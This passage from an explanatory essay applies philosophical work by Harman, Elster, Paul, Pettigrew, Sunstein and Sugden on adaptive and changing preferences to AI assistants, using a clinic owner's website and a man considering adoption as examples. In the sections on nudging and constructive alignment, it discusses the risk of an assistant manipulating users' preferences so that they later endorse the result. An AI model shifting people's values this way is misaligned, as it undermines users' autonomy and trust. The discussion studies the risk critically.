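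Harman concludes that expected gladness is evidence for a choice, but that other facts can defeat it. She would have been glad of working on her paper because working was the better choice. The mother is glad because she loves her son, which doesn't show that having him at fourteen was best. (Harman also applies the argument to parents deciding whether a deaf baby should have a cochlear implant. Part of that discussion assumes that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which she acknowledges is controversial.)

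If Ana is happy with her new page because patients can find appointments, that is good evidence that the page is better. Her happiness is weaker evidence if it comes from the photographs now feeling like part of her clinic. Leo's expectation that he would love an adopted child doesn't show that he should adopt, though he may have other reasons to, such as the child's need for a home.

### Sour grapes

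In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes*, from the early 1980s, the philosopher Jon Elster used the story to argue against the idea that a society should judge its arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, keeping the fox away from the grapes does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he thought he couldn't have them. It would be circular to justify his exclusion by a preference that the exclusion produced.

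People sometimes stop wanting what they can't have, which Elster calls adaptive preference formation. Better information would correct a fox who wrongly believes that the grapes he can't reach are sour, but it wouldn't help one who knows they are sweet and has stopped wanting them. Asking what an informed person would prefer therefore doesn't fully settle which preferences should count.

Suppose Ana's old booking software couldn't display photographs, and over the years she came to think that photographs look tacky on medical websites. Or suppose an adoption agency once told Leo that it didn't accept single men, and he has said ever since that he never wanted children. An assistant that simply acted on these preferences would be enforcing limits that may no longer exist. It could tell Leo that single men can now adopt and see whether he becomes interested. If he does, his indifference was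 probably an adaptation to the agency's rule. If he doesn't, he may never have wanted children, or the adaptation may have become permanent.

Adapting isn't always bad. Someone who can't have children and has built a happy life without them would gain nothing from longing for them. Elster also distinguishes adaptation, which happens without the person noticing, from deliberately trying to change what one wants. If Leo spent a year learning to enjoy a quieter life because he thought it would suit him, his new preference would deserve more respect than one that a refusal had produced without his noticing. On this view, how a person came to have a preference matters more than when they formed it.

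### Choices that change the person choosing

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that Leo has a further problem, because he can't know in advance what he would be choosing. Her term for experiences like parenthood is "transformative". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that they change people in two ways: they teach people what something is like, which can't be learned otherwise, and they alter people's core preferences and goals. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

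1. To choose rationally in the usual way, Leo has to compare how good each life would be for him.
2. How good it would be for him to be a parent depends largely on what being a parent is like.
3. He can't know what it is like until he is one.
4. Becoming a parent may also change what he cares about. Even a perfect preview wouldn't tell him whether to judge that life by his present values or his later ones.
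5. So he can't make this choice rationally just by imagining the two lives and picking the better one.

In her talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends and relatives have already done it, and they say it is the best thing ever. But they now judge by vampires' tastes, and you don't know whether you should want those tastes.

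In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) disputes the third step, at least for pregnancy and parenthood. She adds that even if people couldn't imagine these experiences, they could still choose rationally by relying on what others say about them. She considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they will be thinking of how glad they are that their children exist. An assistant helping Leo could partly avoid this problem by asking parents about their sleep, money and friendships instead of whether they are glad.

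Paul suggests that Leo should ask whether he wants to find out what parenthood is like and who he would become. Rushton, in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, quotes her as saying that even choices that bring hardship have value as discovery, which she calls revelation. Leo can answer Paul's question today, but his answer will reflect how much he values discovery now, so his present preferences still decide the matter. A later Leo, exhausted by parenthood, might care much less about what he had discovered.

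Ana's choice is barely transformative. She can't fully know what running her clinic with the new page is like, but she can try it for two weeks and then switch back. Leo can spend weekends looking after friends' children, but he can't adopt a child for a trial period.

### Giving every self a say

Richard Pettigrew spent over a decade unsure whether to adopt a child, partly because he thought adopting might change his values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), he argues that people should choose by a mixture of their present and future values. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves. The present self makes the decision but has to make it on behalf of the whole group, much as a government chooses for citizens who disagree.

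Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, gives numbers for a case like Leo's.

| Whose values | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Leo now | 12 | 8 |
| Leo later, if he adopts | 4 | 128 |
| Leo later, if he doesn't adopt | 12 | 8 |

To evaluate each life, Pettigrew takes a weighted average of the values that the selves in that life give it. Suppose Leo gives his present self three times as much weight as his future self:

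adopting = ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38

not adopting = ¾ × 12 + ¼ × 12 = 12

So Leo should adopt, although he would currently rather not. The answer changes only if his future self gets less than a thirtieth of the weight.

In Pettigrew's other main example, Leo likes both prospects but slightly prefers parenthood, valuing it at 128 and life without a child at 120. If he doesn't adopt, those values stay the same. If he does, he comes to value parenthood at only 12 and life without a child at 8. With the same weights, adopting scores 99 and not adopting scores 120, so he shouldn't adopt.

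This example is also a problem for a principle Harman left open, that you should do something if you know you will be glad of doing it and would regret not doing it. Leo would be glad he had adopted, because 12 is more than 8, and he would regret not adopting, because 128 is more than 120. But adopting would give him a life he values very little. A system that only asked each Leo which life he preferred would miss this.

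The main objection to Pettigrew's proposal is that nothing fixes the weights. Pettigrew does set some limits. He says Leo should give every self some weight, unless Leo finds that self's values morally abhorrent. Leo may owe extra weight to a past self who made sacrifices for him, or to a future self who will bear most of the consequences. He is allowed, but not required, to give less weight to a self he can't recognise as himself. These limits still permit weights that lead to opposite choices. In the second example, adopting is the wrong choice if the future self gets 25% of the weight, but the right one, by 122 to 120, if it gets 5%.

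The method also needs a common scale. If becoming a parent simply makes Leo use bigger numbers for everything, his 128 may mean no more than his earlier 12. Pettigrew devotes a chapter of his book to such comparisons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a more basic worry that dividing people into moments ignores the practical unity that makes each of them one person.

The choice of weights can decide which page Ana should get. Suppose, as before, that she now values the plain page at 0.6 and the page with photographs at 0.2, but would value the latter at 0.8 after living with it. Suppose also that her tastes won't change if she gets the plain page. If her later self has weight w and her current self has weight 1 − w, the page with photographs scores 0.2 + 0.6w, which exceeds 0.6 only if w is above two-thirds. A high weight for her later self is reasonable because she may use the page for years,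 but equal weights are reasonable too, so a developer who set w without telling her would be choosing her page for her.

### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

Governments and companies already face this problem when they use nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, proposed that nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". In *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, Sunstein (2017) tries to clarify what this means when the nudge itself affects people's judgment.

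The test works well for Luke, who wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, and is grateful when his doctor texts him. It also works for Ted, who has long wanted to stop smoking and finally does when cigarette packets carry pictures of diseased lungs. It works less well for Mary, who likes and keeps whichever health insurance plan is her default, whether it is a cheap one with limited cover or an expensive one with generous cover. Either default makes her better off in her own judgment.

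Sunstein concludes that in cases like Mary's there is "no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis", meaning that someone has to judge directly which plan is better for her. Another option is to see what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. He thinks the test still helps, because it rules out any default that Mary would end up disliking. But he admits that a nudge that passes the test by changing people's preferences isn't entirely comforting, and he quotes the end of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where Winston Smith comes to love Big Brother.

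The economist Robert Sugden replies with another of Sunstein's examples. Thomas is unsure about an operation, and will agree to it or refuse it depending on which risks his doctor emphasises. Sunstein assumes that Thomas will be happy with whatever he decides. Sugden points out that Thomas might read a website with the opposite emphasis just before the operation and wish he had chosen differently. Thomas's judgment can't determine how the choice should be presented if it depends on the presentation. Sunstein would have to assume that Thomas has a preference underlying all his judgments, and Sugden objects to that assumption here, as he does in his criticism of preference purification.

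They also disagree about how common cases like Ted's are. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online, 70% said they had some problem with self-control. Sugden replies that the question covered any problem, however small, and that its opening words, "Many people believe", were a nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools to restrain themselves. One British betting firm with 2.7 million online customers let gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts, and about 3,000 accounts a week were locked.

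Sunstein's position is strongest where welfare can be measured without relying on Mary's or Thomas's current opinion, for example by medical bills or survival rates. Ana's phone calls are such a measure, but they can't show whether she should have photographs that neither help nor hinder her patients. Leo's case is harder still. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the test gives no single answer for life-changing choices, because people might be happy either way. They think looking directly at welfare might settle such cases, though such different goods may be impossible to compare.

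Pettigrew would change the test to require Leo's approval both before and after the nudge, each time using the weighted values of all his selves. If a government nudged Leo into adopting and asked him only afterwards, he would approve, but only because the nudge had changed his values. In the first example, the nudge could pass Pettigrew's test. If Leo has never set any weights, the government needs strong evidence that he would choose weights that favoured the nudge at both times. Otherwise, Pettigrew says, it would be shaping its citizens' aims, which is an abuse of power even if they later endorse those aims. He suggests that the same may apply to anyone with great power over a person's life, which could include a company whose assistant advises millions of people.

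### Judging the process

Pettigrew objects to such a nudge because of who changed Leo's aims, so the objection would apply whether his old or new aims were better. Some AI researchers go further and judge the whole process by which people's preferences change, rather than trying to pick the one true set of preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, just as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or that a preference in one setting applies in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options and doesn't pretend to know which is best. It lets people's values develop without manipulating or restricting them, and it takes account of other people's interests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works partly this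 way, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would personally enjoy it.

They want the people affected by a system to negotiate these standards. For a booking page, that would include patients, who need to be able to read it, and the staff whose faces would appear on it. Ana's growing love of photographs doesn't determine whether her receptionist must appear in one. Leo's assistant would explain what adoption involves and help him think it through, but it wouldn't try to maximise the satisfaction of either Leo.

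Kanwal and Tran offer a more mathematical version, which they call constructive alignment. A system should still try to improve people's well-being, but only in ways that meet five conditions:

- It shouldn't create too much conflict between someone's immediate wants and their deeper commitments.
- At the end, the person should endorse what happened.
- It should change the person's preferences only within set limits.
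- It shouldn't make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

Someone the system has won over will endorse the result, so the second condition can't prevent manipulation and the other conditions have to. Final reward, one of the eight objectives Carroll and colleagues compare, has the same weakness. To limit the system's influence, Kanwal and Tran compare the person's expected preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, such as an ordinary human adviser. They cap both the gap at each step and the total of the gaps.

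Suppose Ana's liking for photographs, measured from 0 to 1, would stay at 0.3 with a human designer but rises to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 over three weeks with the assistant. The weekly gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which total 0.6. But a change of 0.1 that lasts a year adds up to 5.2, while a change of 0.6 that disappears after two weeks adds up to 1.2. The rule therefore penalises small, lasting changes more than large, brief ones, even if the small change is something Ana is glad to have learned.

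Judging a process also requires values, because someone has to decide how much influence is too much, what counts as manipulation and which baseline to use. Kanwal and Tran accept this. They say that their conditions aren't uniquely correct, and that no intervention is a poor baseline when someone's existing preferences involve addiction or discrimination. In Leo's case, people might disagree about whether a friend's enthusiastic description of parenthood is helpful or puts pressure on him.

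They reply that every approach makes such choices, and that it is better to make them openly, so people can examine them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people with conflicting values can still benefit from shared rules. Leo's friends may disagree about whether he should adopt, but they can agree that the assistant shouldn't lie to him or hide the downsides. People can also agree on such rules before a system can change anyone's mind about the case at hand.

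These replies show that a process can be easier to agree on than an outcome, but not that every such agreement is fair. People who have grown used to manipulative apps might accept weak rules, much as the fox accepted life without grapes. A fair process can also lead to different results. Ana could end up wanting a different page depending on whether she sees the plain page or the photographs first, even if she is well informed and free of pressure in either case. Supporters of this view would have to accept both preferences as legitimate.

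### Where the views agree

None of these views treats a later preference as authoritative just because it came later. For Harman, its authority depends on why Leo would be glad, and for Elster, on whether he had other options. Pettigrew gives Leo's later preference weight but doesn't always let it decide. Sunstein, who comes closest to trusting people's later judgments, looks for further evidence when they would approve of either result. The same reasons count against automatically preferring Leo's present view, which may come from an old refusal or from not knowing what parenthood is like.

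Their practical advice for Ana is also similar. The assistant should let her use both pages, tell her how each affects the number of phone calls, and make it easy to switch back. If she then chooses the photographs and can say what she likes about them, it has little reason to overrule her in favour of the note she wrote on the first day. IREF's *Sugden's response to behavioural paternalism* describes Sugden's own alternative, which fits this advice well. He values people's opportunity to choose, whether or not their choices are consistent, and holds them responsible for their past, present and future actions.

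Keeping options open helps Leo less. He can adopt later if he doesn't adopt now, but he can't undo an adoption, so if he always protected his options, he would wait until he was too old. The views also differ on whether anyone may push him. Pettigrew would allow it with strong enough evidence about the weights Leo gives his different selves, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the assistant stay neutral on a choice this hard. An assistant will rarely have such evidence, so under either view it usually shouldn't push. It could put Leo in touch with people who adopted and people who decided against it, including some who regret their choice. It could also ask him how much weight he wants to give the preferences of the person he might become, and then leave the decision to him.
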